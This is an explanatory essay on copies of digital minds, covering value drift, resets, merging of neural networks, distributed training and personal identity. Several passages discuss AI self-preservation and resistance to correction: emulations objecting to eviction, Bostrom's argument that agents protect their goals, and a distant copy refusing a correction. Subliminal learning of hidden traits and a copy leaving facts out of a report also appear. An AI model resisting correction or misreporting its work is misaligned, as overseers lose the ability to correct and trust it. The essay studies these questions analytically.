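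That arrangement depends on the archive being close. Beren points out that someone who lives inside a civilisation doesn't need to know how to found another one, but a probe sent to a distant galaxy does. Combined with the rule for sending and fetching, this suggests that parts near the centre of a large mind would carry little of the archive and differ a great deal from one another, while each distant outpost would set out with nearly all of it. Two outposts in opposite directions might then share more old memories than two neighbours at the centre, although neither would know much about what the other had done since.

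## Would the copies keep the same values?

If the Mars copy's values have drifted, sending its memories to Earth won't bring the copies back into agreement. Carl Shulman proposed a way to keep copies' values from drifting apart, but Robin Hanson argued that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

### Shulman's resets

The exchange grew out of a blog post that Shulman wrote in November 2008. According to the summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations*, improved emulations would keep outcompeting older ones, and the older ones would probably object to being evicted from their hardware. If they were also smarter, faster and better unified than humans, they could be very dangerous.

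Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a *superorganism* as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. To get members like this, the operators save the state of a promising emulation. Every copy they start from that state begins with the same motives and loyalties, so they can learn about all of them by testing a few. They give those few psychological tests, put them in staged situations and watch their software directly.

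Once the operators have a saved state they trust, they start as many copies from it as they need, and regularly delete them and start fresh ones. A copy's values may still drift while it works, but its replacement starts with the original values. With daily resets, no copy is more than a day's drift from the saved state, even after ten years.

The operators on Mars and at Alpha Centauri already have the saved state, so they could keep resetting their copies to it even if they lost contact with Earth. But a Mars copy that started afresh every morning would never get to know Wim. If it promised one evening to keep his secret, it would forget both the secret and the promise by the next day.

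Shulman has a partial remedy for jobs that need more knowledge. Once a copy has learned what it needs, the operators can save its state and run short-lived copies from that. On Mars, they could save the state of a copy that knows Wim. They would have to test its loyalties again, though, because the months it spent getting to know him might have changed them.

Forgetting is sometimes useful. Shulman imagines two rival states that enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams of copies from both sides. If the operators regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, each side can worry less that the other will learn its military secrets.

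An emulation might consent to deletion because it thinks losing a day and starting again from last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening, or because it cares more about the group's cause than about its own life, as some soldiers do. Shulman argues that groups of such emulations would be much more productive, partly because they could always work from a saved state in which the emulation was rested and alert. In a competitive market, even a modest advantage could let them outbid emulations that insisted on staying alive, so he expects them to dominate unless someone regulates the market. He doesn't think this would necessarily be good, since the same method could staff an army and a police force with billions of identical loyalists.

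### Hanson's reply

Hanson had already considered how copies diverge when he debated the bioethicist James Hughes by email in 2006 (published as Hanson and Hughes 2007, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*). He leaned towards treating copies mostly as separate individuals because he expected them to diverge quickly. Shulman cites this debate for the worry that different experiences will change copies' values, and Shulman's resets are meant to prevent such changes.

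Hanson didn't respond to Shulman's paper at first. A post on LessWrong, *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, complained that he kept writing about the economics of uploads without mentioning it. He responded in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*.

His reply begins with an intuition he thinks lies behind the paper, that a mind's values might fit in a fairly small file that never changes. Working out how to act on the values could be hard, but storing them would take almost none of a large mind's resources. Giving every part of the mind the same file would then be no harder than giving each part a different one. Shulman doesn't put it this way in the paper, but the reasoning holds if such a file exists. The Mars link described earlier could send a one-megabyte file in a third of a second.

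Hanson doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it. If the Mars copy's values depend on the same connections as its memories and skills, nobody can send the values separately. In the worst case, an update to its values would be as large as its whole state, which the same link would take 463 days to send. Loading that update would also overwrite what the receiver had learned. Hanson adds that when parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

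He also points out that successful systems in evolution and in human organisations often enforce shared values on a small scale, but much less on a large one. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a firm's employees agree more than a nation's citizens. This is reasonable evidence that values are hard to share across large groups, but none of those groups could start every member from the same tested state.

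Hanson thinks testing for loyalty has a hidden drawback. He argues that genetic and cultural evolution have spent a long time fitting human minds for loyal teams, so making them more loyal still would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. That doesn't quite follow, because members of human teams have different genes and often compete with one another, so evolution sometimes favored disloyalty. This may be why people are less than perfectly loyal, rather than because loyalty makes them think less flexibly.

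Hanson's best argument is that copies may not need the same values to work together. Property, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to terms that gave each copy certain resources and ended that copy's life when it could no longer pay. But contracts need someone to enforce them. If the Centauri copy broke one, a ruling from a court on Earth would arrive at least 8.8 years after the breach. So the farther apart copies are, the more reason they have to want shared values, and the harder it is to correct a copy whose values have changed.

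Hanson concludes that shared values might support somewhat larger groups than today's, but not a whole civilisation. He also notes that copies with identical values can still coordinate badly, for instance because they have different information.

### Storing values for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue more generally in *AGI and Lock-in* that values could last. They claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years and plausibly trillions. Written rules can't do this well, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, whereas a stored mind could answer such questions.

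The stored information would need protection from damage, and the simplest method is a majority vote. Suppose a station keeps three versions of the values file, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. The vote can go wrong only if at least two are corrupted, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. That overstates the danger, because if the station votes bit by bit, two damaged versions do no harm unless the damage is in the same place.

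A 0.03% chance per year of losing the file is far too high over a million years, but it shrinks quickly as the station adds versions. With five versions, the chance is about one in 100,000 per year, and with eleven, one in 2.3 billion. A station that repaired eleven versions every year would have roughly a one in 2,300 chance of losing the file in a million years. It could do this without contacting Earth, much as it would repair ordinary memories.

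These figures assume that the errors are independent. A fire could destroy all eleven versions if they were in the same room. The station could guard against that by spreading them out, but every version would still contain any mistake in the original file. For example, if the designers never tested how the saved state responds to a friend's request for secrecy, and it responds badly, then every version will respond badly and the vote will be unanimous and wrong. A vote also gives little protection against deliberate change, because anyone who can rewrite most of the versions controls the result.

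An intact file doesn't guarantee that a mind will keep acting on it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction can ensure that a program runs correctly, but a mind running correctly can still learn something that changes its values. They suggest that several minds with slightly different backgrounds could judge a question separately and then vote. This would filter out random drift, but not a change that every copy shares. If living among humans taught every copy to value loyalty more, for example, they would all vote for loyalty.

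Their claim about millions of years depends on several conditions. Someone would have to learn how to give AI systems the intended goals, and invest enough in keeping them stable. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would also have to set up an institution to pursue those goals and give it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this would be feasible, and say little about whether anyone would do it.

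Finnveden and colleagues consider the argument about storage solid. They are less sure about motivation, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. A society that stayed stable for trillions of years would have to survive space travel and unknown physical events, and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that such a society is possible.

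### Why values would change

Experience is the most obvious cause of drift. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, with no clear boundary between them and everything else a person learns. A digital mind might have the same problem even if it didn't start as a brain scan. Westover and Khandelwal helped write a scenario for the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a future AI system needs long-term memory to work on research for months. Its values change as a result. Sometimes it decides to revise them after thinking about moral philosophy, and sometimes it notices that its attitude to something like democracy has changed and doesn't know why.

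New concepts can also unsettle old values. To keep the promise to tell "nobody" about Wim's illness, for example, the Mars copy has to decide whether another copy counts as somebody. Another copy might interpret the same words differently, and then the two would have different values in practice, although neither copy's file of values had changed.

Selection can change the values of a whole population even if no copy changes its mind. Suppose one copy in a thousand is unusually keen on making more copies, and its kind multiplies 5% faster each year than the rest. After 142 years, that kind will be the majority. Majority votes on the stored files can't prevent this, because no file has been damaged. The evolution of values that Hanson predicted in 1994 would work this way, with falling wages favouring the few uploads most willing to work for very little. In the debate with Hughes, he said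 avoiding such selection would require severe limits on how many copies anyone could make. Hughes was willing to accept limits and thought a society could also pass laws favouring other traits.

Shulman's superorganisms could limit their own copying, since their members would share an interest in doing so, but they would still face competition from other superorganisms. Shulman worries that if a change to an emulation's software raised productivity but risked altering its values, competitors might have to adopt it or fail.

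In a later essay, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson considers values that people pick up from those around them. It is much harder to follow different norms from one's neighbours than to try a new song, so he argues that such norms improve mainly when some cultures outcompete others. He thinks cultures now change faster and face less competition than they did centuries ago, so their norms may be drifting in harmful directions. Digital minds would inherit our norms, and he sees no reason to expect their cultures to drift at a very different rate, relative to the faster pace of everything else in their world.

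Hanson does expect selection among the copies to be much stronger, because poverty could kill them as it once killed our ancestors. He sees this as a possible benefit, since it might eliminate harmful norms. Copies that wanted to keep their original values would see selection as another threat. Resets would help only partly, because a copy that starts each day with last century's values still has to work with neighbours whose values have changed.

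### Would the copies want to stay the same?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent has a general reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A mind that can easily copy itself or move to a new body may not need to keep any particular body running, and Bostrom suggests that keeping the same goals could be a key part of survival for such minds.

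He lists some exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win the trust of potential partners, or because others care what its goals are. It might also drop part of its goals if that part takes too much storage and processing for how rarely it matters. This resembles the decision about unused memory. For example, a copy on a station with no animals might consider deleting its concern for animals. If values fit in a small file, that would save almost nothing, and the copy would be missing something important if it later came across animals or anything like them.

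The remaining exception on Bostrom's list is a goal about one's own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. People often have such goals, and they also change their values because they were never quite sure what those values were. The Mars copy might say that it had been too ready to pass on what people told it in confidence, and that it should have known this before Wim taught it. If so, restoring its saved state would erase a moral lesson, and the Earth copies might do better to learn from the Mars copy than to correct it.

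Finnveden and colleagues also see a danger in too much stability, since it could lock in bad values permanently. They think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This requires some way to tell moral learning from drift, and they suggest three signs that a mind has drifted:

- its new wishes plainly contradict values that it once stated clearly
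- an earlier version of it, given a short and faithful summary of its new wishes, would be sure that it had broken a rule it never wanted broken
- its conclusions depend on something that it agrees shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments

The Earth operators could check the Mars copy for the last two signs. They could start several fresh copies from the saved state and tell each one about Wim, beginning with the friendship for some and with the doctor's need to know for others. If nearly all approved of the promise, the Mars copy probably applied its old values to a new case. If their answers depended on which part they heard first, the old values might not have settled the question.

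An institution that feared drift enough could avoid arguments that might cause it. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values could last if its holders banned philosophy. They also raise the possibility that minds which keep reflecting might all end up behaving in very similar ways, wherever they started. If so, distant copies could come to agree without exchanging messages, and a ban on reflection would prevent that agreement.

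### Same values, opposed aims

Suppose the power fails in the building on Earth, and the backup battery can run only one of the two copies there. Both have the same values file, which includes the line "I want to survive". Even if their states match bit for bit when the power fails, each wants the battery for itself, because "I" refers to a different copy in each file.

| What both files say | What the Mars copy wants | What an Earth copy wants |
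|---|---|---|
| "I survive" | The Mars copy survives | The Earth copy survives |
| "My friends do well" | Wim does well | Its friends on Earth do well |
| "Wim recovers" | Wim recovers | Wim recovers |
| "At least one of us five survives" | At least one of the five survives | At least one of the five survives |

The first two lines are *agent-relative*, meaning that the goal depends on who holds it. The last two describe how the world should be, so every copy that holds them wants the same outcome. Finnveden and colleagues expect copies of a human brain to come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. One of Hanson's readers made the related point about superorganisms that emulations that all believe the individual comes first would share a value but be no more willing to sacrifice themselves.

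A goal can refer to the agent that holds it in a way that is easy to miss. One of Bostrom's examples of a simple goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the agent's "future lightcone", meaning everywhere its actions could ever have an effect. The Earth and Centauri copies have slightly different light cones, so even this goal isn't quite the same for both. The difference would hardly ever matter, but a goal like "make paperclips here" would immediately give them different aims.

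A mind that expects to be copied has a reason to prevent conflicts between its copies beforehand. Shulman imagines an emulation, A, that cares equally about its two future copies, B and C, but about nobody else. Suppose B can later give up one hour of computing time to save C three hours. A would want B to do it, because the copies would gain two hours overall. But if B cares only about itself and its own future copies, it will refuse. A can avoid this by changing its values before the copying, so that B and C each care equally about both of them. After the copying it may be too late, because B has no selfish reason to accept a change that would lead it to give up an hour.

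### When a correction comes from far away

Human-like values usually take months or years to change, so a delay of minutes hardly matters. If the Earth copies notice that the Mars copy is drifting, they can send their concerns within half an hour. A correction reaches Alpha Centauri at least 8.8 years after the copy there sent the news that prompted it. By then, a copy running at a thousand times human speed would have had 8,800 years of experience.

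Finnveden and colleagues lean towards having one central group interpret an institution's values, with everyone else trying to do what that group intends and asking it about unclear cases. They acknowledge that the speed of light could limit this. The Centauri station couldn't wait for answers from Earth, so it would need its own interpreters. These could start from the same saved state as Earth's, but over time the two groups might interpret the same values differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that distant groups could carry the same rules, agreed in advance, for settling such differences if they meet.

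Suppose the Earth copies conclude that they have all put too much weight on keeping secrets, and send the Centauri copy a correction. By Bostrom's reasoning, the Centauri copy has some reason to refuse, because the correction would make it less likely to pursue what it now wants. If its values have drifted, it will judge the correction by the drifted values. But the Earth copies may have drifted instead, in which case accepting the correction would spread the drift. A digital signature could prove that the message came from Earth, but not that the senders' values were still sound.

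The Centauri copy could get another opinion without waiting for Earth. It could start several fresh copies from the state it brought with it and show them the Earth copies' argument. That might take days. If most of them agreed, the Centauri copy would have good evidence that the correction fits the values they all started with.

The test is biased towards old values, though. The Earth copies may have reached their view after years of seeing what secrets did to people, and a fresh copy might not be convinced by a summary. The Earth copies could send a record of those experiences for the fresh copies to live through. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that testers who take in the same information may drift in the same way, so their agreement would no longer show whether the Earth copies had learned something or merely changed.

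## Can copies that have diverged be merged again?

Suppose the Mars copy comes home after ten years, and it and an Earth copy want to become one mind that remembers both lives. *Merging* means combining two diverged copies, or what they have learned, into one state.

When two programmers have edited separate versions of a file, software can merge them by comparing each with the original. It keeps a change if only one programmer changed that line, but a person has to decide if both changed it differently. Max M's idea of storing a shared core would let copies of a mind do this with any memories they kept as separate records, and data types like the add-only set can merge such records without conflict. A neural network is harder to merge because each connection helps store many memories.

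For example, suppose two connections, A and B, determine how much a mind trusts someone. A is active for every technician and B only for Wim, and the mind's trust in a person is the total of the active connections. The Mars copy gets to know Wim, and its trust in him rises to +2. Its learning rule splits the change equally between A and B. The Earth copy has bad experiences with other technicians, and its trust in them falls to −1, which changes only A.

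| | A | B | Trust in Wim (A + B) | Trust in other technicians (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mars copy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Earth copy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both changes added | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps both lessons | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Averaging the copies or adding their changes together weakens both lessons. The last row keeps both lessons in full, but it requires a value of 3 for B, which neither copy ever had. A mind could reach that value by going back over both sets of experiences and adjusting its connections until it retained both lessons. If the two lessons had used different connections, adding the changes would have worked.

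Merging separate records from two copies can also produce a contradiction, even when each copy's beliefs are consistent. Suppose both copies remember the supervisor saying that someone had inspected the pump. The Mars copy thinks she is always right, so it believes in the inspection. The Earth copy thinks she is often wrong and believes that nobody inspected it. If a merge took the Mars copy's opinion of the supervisor and the Earth copy's belief about the pump, the resulting mind would believe that she is always right, that she said someone inspected the pump, and that nobody did.

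### Growing two minds together

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose joining minds while they are running, by connecting two or more brains until each mind can consciously recall what the others know. They call the result a *coalescence*. Their model is the human brain, in which 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two hemispheres. When surgeons cut these fibres, the halves behave like two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Sotala and Valpola think millions of links between two brains would produce one mind with a single stream of attention. The brain implant they could cite in 2012 had 96 electrodes, far fewer than the millions of links needed. If both brains were emulations on the same computer, though, a link between them might be no harder to add than a link within one of them.

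A mind like this could attend to only one thing at a time. To let several streams of thought share one store of memories, Sotala and Valpola propose an *exocortex*, an artificial extension that works by the same rules as the brain's outer layer, the cortex. Their argument depends on three assumptions:

- The whole cortex uses variations of one learning procedure, so engineers wouldn't have to copy hundreds. In young animals, for instance, the region that normally handles hearing learns to handle vision if surgeons connect it to the eyes.
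- Attention arises from a competition. Each area of the cortex pushes its neighbours towards representing the same thing it does, until most of them agree. An exocortex with enough connections could take part in this.
- The cortex can move memories from one place to another, so some of a person's memories would gradually spread into the exocortex.

The brain and the exocortex would first have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days and more likely months or years. After that, people could link their exocortices. Each stream of thought would change the same connections, so each could recall what the others had learned.

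Copies of one mind would start with an advantage, because their signals had the same meanings when they were copied. Sharing live connections would also avoid the problem shown in the table. If a bad experience with another technician lowered A, the next meeting with Wim would raise B to compensate. But the streams of thought would have to run close together. Copies on Earth and Mars would each change their own version of the connections and combine them later, which would bring the problem back. Sotala and Valpola say that the changes from each stream have to be combined, but they don't say how to combine changes that conflict.

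Minds could also share memories without merging. One mind could receive part of another's exocortex, or part of its emulated brain, while keeping its own thoughts and aims. Sotala and Valpola imagine public collections of memories and skills that anyone could absorb. They leave open whether memories can be transferred without also transferring values.

They also list reasons why minds might be unable or unwilling to merge. The process might leave the combined mind insane. Two minds might think that they want the same thing and then find out that they don't, like two communists who merge and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could plant a flawed mind for others to merge with. Some minds will want to preserve their identity, although such a mind might let a copy of itself merge. (Whether the merged mind would be either of the earlier people depends on one's theory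 of personal identity.)

Secrets and contracts also complicate merging. The Mars copy can't merge fully without giving the Earth copy Wim's secret. If the Earth copy promised the mission's doctor to report any illness it heard about, the merged mind would have made both promises and could keep only one. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind is bound by the contracts its predecessors signed, and note that similar questions already arise with dissociative identity disorder.

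### Reporting back instead

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations that does not rely on merging copies. An emulation with a short task to do makes a temporary copy, which Hanson calls a "spur". The spur does the work and reports the result, and the original learns only what is in the report. The spur then either ends or retires to a much slower life that costs less to run.

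A report leaves out much of what the copy learned. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a spur that works for eight hours forms about 57,600 bits of lasting memory. A 300-word report, at five bits a word, contains 1,500 bits, or less than 3% of that. The loss hardly matters if the spur was checking a contract, but it matters a lot if the spur was learning the violin. A report also lets the copy choose what to leave out, so the Mars copy could report on its ten years without mentioning Wim's illness. After ten years, it would also lose far more by ending than a spur does after a day. Retiring it instead would be better, since the Earth copy could still ask it questions.

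### What happens when engineers average networks

Nobody has two copies of a human mind to experiment on, but engineers often merge artificial neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and training changes them in many small steps. The simplest way to merge two networks of the same design is to average each pair of corresponding weights.

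Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when diverged copies of a neural network can be merged in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of a network with random starting weights and trained both to recognise the same pictures, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. Then they mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions and measured each mixture's errors. For every network except the smallest, the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing, even though each copy worked well by itself.

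Training the network for a while before copying it changed the result. For one small network, doing 3% of the training before the split was enough for mixtures of its copies to work about as well as the copies themselves. Two larger networks, trained on a big collection of photographs, needed 16% and 20%. A likely reason is that copies that start from random weights give their parts different jobs. One might use a certain unit to detect edges while the other uses it for colour, and a unit with averaged connections would do neither well. *Model Merging* (2026) describes training as settling early into one connected region of good solutions.

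This is encouraging for copies of an adult mind, which separate long after their parts have taken on their functions. But Frankle and colleagues trained all their copies on the same images, while the Mars and Earth copies have learned from different experiences.

Engineers also merge networks that have learned different things. They start from one trained *base model*, train copies of it on different tasks, and combine the changes. Averaging the weights of *N* copies is the same as adding the average change to the base model. If θ₀ is the base model and Δ₁ to Δ*ₙ* are the changes, the merged model is

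θ₀ + (Δ₁ + … + Δ*ₙ*)/*N*.

Averaging the weights of *N* copies divides any change that only one copy made by *N*. With five copies, everything that only the Mars copy had learned would shrink to a fifth of its strength. Engineers can add the changes at full strength instead, but then changes that several copies share may come out too large.

Some merges fail whichever method engineers use. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found combinations of tasks for which merging always reduced performance drastically. These failures correlated with incompatibilities in how the networks had come to represent information. Conflicts between weight changes, the conventional explanation, hardly predicted which merges would fail. So conflicts between individual weights, like the one in the table, may be a smaller problem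 than they seem, and the bigger danger is that two copies have come to organise what they know differently.

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, also found that copies merge better if they trained on material the base model already knew fairly well. That is a problem for the Mars copy, because the saved state knew nothing about Wim, and the memories most worth merging are the ones the other copies lack. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the usual tests check each ability separately. Much of the apparent success disappears when a task requires the merged model to combine abilities from different copies.

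If averaging fails, engineers can train a new network to imitate the old ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes doing this with groups of networks, including some used for speech recognition, and getting much of the benefit of the group in a single network. The old networks don't need to organise their knowledge in the same way. But the new network learns only what comes up in training, so it may lack memories that the training didn't cover.

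### Training one network in several places

Merging works best when copies do it often. In DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", several sites each train their own copy of a network on different data. After a set number of steps, they average their changes, use the result to update a shared version, and resume training from it. The update also includes some momentum from earlier rounds, which works better than plain averaging. Synchronising every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to about a hundredth.

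Synchronising less often reduces quality only slightly. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares language models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Two machines reached a perplexity of 34.13 when they synchronised at every step, 35.35 when they synchronised every 128 steps, and 36.37 when they synchronised every 512 steps. The last two runs required 94 and 23.6 gigabytes of communication, respectively. With four machines, synchronising every 128 steps gave a better result than synchronising at every step, so some of these differences may be noise.

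*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version in which the sites don't wait for one another. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and sends one at each step while training continues. A central program combines fragments from whichever sites have sent them, and gives more influence to sites that have processed more data. The Google team compares this trade-off to the CAP theorem, since they give up identical weights everywhere so that training can continue when machines fail.

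*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 billion bits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 billion bits per second, compared with 198 billion for conventional training. In real training runs, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained ones.

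Other work relaxes the requirements further. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods still work when sites have different kinds of data, or when only some of them can take part in a round. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronisation with approximate synchronisation, which only moves the sites' weights closer together. Quality declines gradually as delays grow.

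Sites on Earth and Mars could probably train a network this way. If a step took ten seconds, a signal's 24-minute round trip would last 144 steps. If the sites synchronised every 512 steps and stopped to wait for each other, they would lose only about a fifth of their time. A round trip to Alpha Centauri would last 28 million steps.

In this method, a site that receives a new version of a fragment overwrites its own, including anything learned while the update was on its way. A training site can tolerate this because it has plenty more data, but it is a serious drawback for copies of a mind, because the Mars copy would lose its latest memories each time. The tests also measure general ability, not whether a fact that one site encountered once, such as Wim's illness, is still there after the averaging.

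### Sending only the weights that changed

Copies could save more bandwidth if learning changed only a few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training a language model by rewarding good answers changed only 5% to 30% of its weights and left the rest practically the same.

Suppose a tenth of a model's weights change and each weight takes 16 bits to store. Averaged over all the weights, identifying the changed ones takes about 0.47 bits per weight, and sending their new values takes another 1.6. The total is about an eighth of what sending every weight would take. For a model with 12 billion weights, the update would shrink from 24 gigabytes to about 3.

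Engineers can also force the change to be small. In *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, they leave the original weights alone and train a compact add-on. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, a typical add-on has 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Copies of a digital mind could send each other these add-ons if they could learn what they needed within that limit.

### Traits that come along uninvited

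In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called *subliminal learning*, which bears on whether memories can be transferred without values. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything but numbers, and trained a second copy of the same model, the "student", on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often answered "cat". Harmful behaviour can pass between models in the same way.

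*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though it can cross between models if the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, strengthened the effect by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which suggests that it depends on details of the weights that have no meaning in themselves. The signal also seems to be spread widely through the teacher's internal activity, since students in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) that learned to match a small random part of that activity still picked up much of the preference.

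Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a LoRA add-on. It also depended on the instructions that came before each question. One student named the wolf 50% of the time with the instructions used in training but only 13% of the time without them, compared with 9% for the untrained model. However, Hu and colleagues produced the effect in models that had seemed immune by training only the part that converts text into numbers. They also identified the teacher's favourite animal from the number sequences in 18 of 20 attempts, sometimes even when the student had not learned the preference. The data therefore contained information about the preference, and whether a student learned it depended on how it was trained.

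This is most likely when two minds share an origin, as copies do. If an Earth copy trained itself to imitate thousands of the Mars copy's maintenance reports, it might pick up some of the Mars copy's loyalty to Wim, even if no report mentioned him. Reading and remembering a few reports is a different process, and we can infer little about it from these experiments. But they do show that a value can be passed on through data even after every mention of it has been removed.

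### Sharing weights and sharing sentences

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks merging gives digital minds a great advantage over ours. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he argued that thousands of identical digital agents could each study different data, then share what they learned by averaging their weight changes. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said copies with a trillion connections would exchange around a trillion bits. People have to use sentences, which hold roughly 100 bits each, according to a summary of one of his lectures on the website Stellar Moments. By these figures, one exchange of weights equals ten billion sentences, which would take nearly 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds. The Mars link, at 25 million bits per second, could send a trillion bits in about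 eleven hours.

The comparison overstates the advantage of sharing weights, because a trillion bits of weight changes need not contain a trillion bits of new information. "Wim is ill, and I promised to tell nobody" fits in one sentence, and an Earth copy would understand it at once because it already knows what illness and promises are. Hinton's point is strong for skills, which are much harder to convey in sentences.

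A physicist raised other objections in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*. Today's language models mostly learn before their release, so copies in public use don't pool what they learn from each conversation. The physicist also asked what would happen if one copy needed to raise a weight that another needed to lower. DiLoCo provides a partial answer, because its sites constantly compute conflicting changes to the weights, and averaging them still improves the model. But those sites train toward one goal and start each round from the same weights. Neither would be true of two copies that had spent ten years apart.

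### Would it work on minds like ours?

An emulation's state includes more than the strengths of its connections. Brains grow new connections and lose old ones, so the Mars copy may have a synapse where the Earth copy has none. Engineers could treat a missing synapse as having zero strength, but they would also have to merge the two copies' current activity. If a neuron is firing in one copy and silent in the other, there is no sensible halfway state. The copies might have to merge during something like dreamless sleep, when their current activity would matter less.

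The experiments on artificial networks are therefore better evidence about digital minds that learn as those networks do than about emulated brains. For an emulated brain, they mainly suggest what to try first, which is merging early and often and replaying the experiences behind any lessons that averaging has weakened. Replaying ten years of experience at ten times human speed would take a year, but the copies could replay only the most important parts.

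Sotala and Valpola, citing Shulman, note that uploads willing to let their copies be deleted could practise by trying many ways of merging and keeping the one that worked best. This is a lot to ask, because each failure might be a confused or frightened person. Somebody would have to check that the merged mind still remembered Wim's illness and the promise. The Mars copy could do that without breaking its word to Wim, unless merging with the Earth copy's duplicate had already revealed the illness to that duplicate.

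## Are diverged copies still the same person?

If the Earth copy and the Mars copy are each the same person who existed before the copying, then they must also be the same person as each other, because identity is *transitive*: if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. But the Earth copy can be asleep while the Mars copy is awake, and it seems nobody can be both at once.

Better synchronisation can make two copies more alike, but it can't make them one and the same thing, which is what identity means here. Even if they matched exactly, the operators could switch off one and leave the other running.

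Philosophers call it *fission* when two or more later people continue one earlier person, and their usual examples involve brains. In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit discusses a case from David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived the loss of half their brains, so he would presumably have survived if only one of the transplants had worked. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" But the two halves are exactly similar, so nothing could make the man one of the resulting people rather than the other, and if he were both, they would be the same person as each other.

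### One person in two places

One answer is that a single person can be asleep in one body and awake in another. Parfit doesn't find this absurd. He imagines being able to disconnect the halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he divides his mind and works on one calculation with each hand. In each stream of thought he is unaware of the other, though he can see the other hand moving. When he reunites his mind, he seems to remember working out both calculations. It is natural to say that one person did all of this.

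But that division was brief and took place in one body. If the halves lived at opposite ends of the earth for years, they might not recognise each other, and Parfit thinks it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people. Two copies in one building that pooled their thoughts every few minutes would be a lot like the exam, but the Mars copy is unlike it because it has spent months living its own life with Wim.

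### Surviving without being the same person

Parfit's own solution is to stop asking which of the later people is the earlier one. He starts from two relations. People at different times are *psychologically connected* if direct links join them, such as the link between a memory and the experience it came from, or between an intention and the action that carried it out. They are *psychologically continuous* if overlapping chains of such links join them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes an old woman who remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten being a student, although she still remembered it when she was a lawyer. She is psychologically continuous with the student even though no direct memory links them.

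Parfit suggests calling an earlier and a later person the same person if they are psychologically continuous and neither is continuous with anyone else alive at the other's time. When one person branches into two, he stops talking about identity and says that the earlier person survives as two people without being either of them. Each copy is related to the earlier person as you are related to yourself yesterday, and Parfit argues that this relation contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.

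The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his rule has a strange result. If copying preserves psychological continuity, copying a brain's state into another brain ends the first person's existence, even if the original brain is unharmed. In the running example, the rule implies that the person in the building on Earth ceased to exist when a second copy started up, although nothing had happened to the hardware on Earth.

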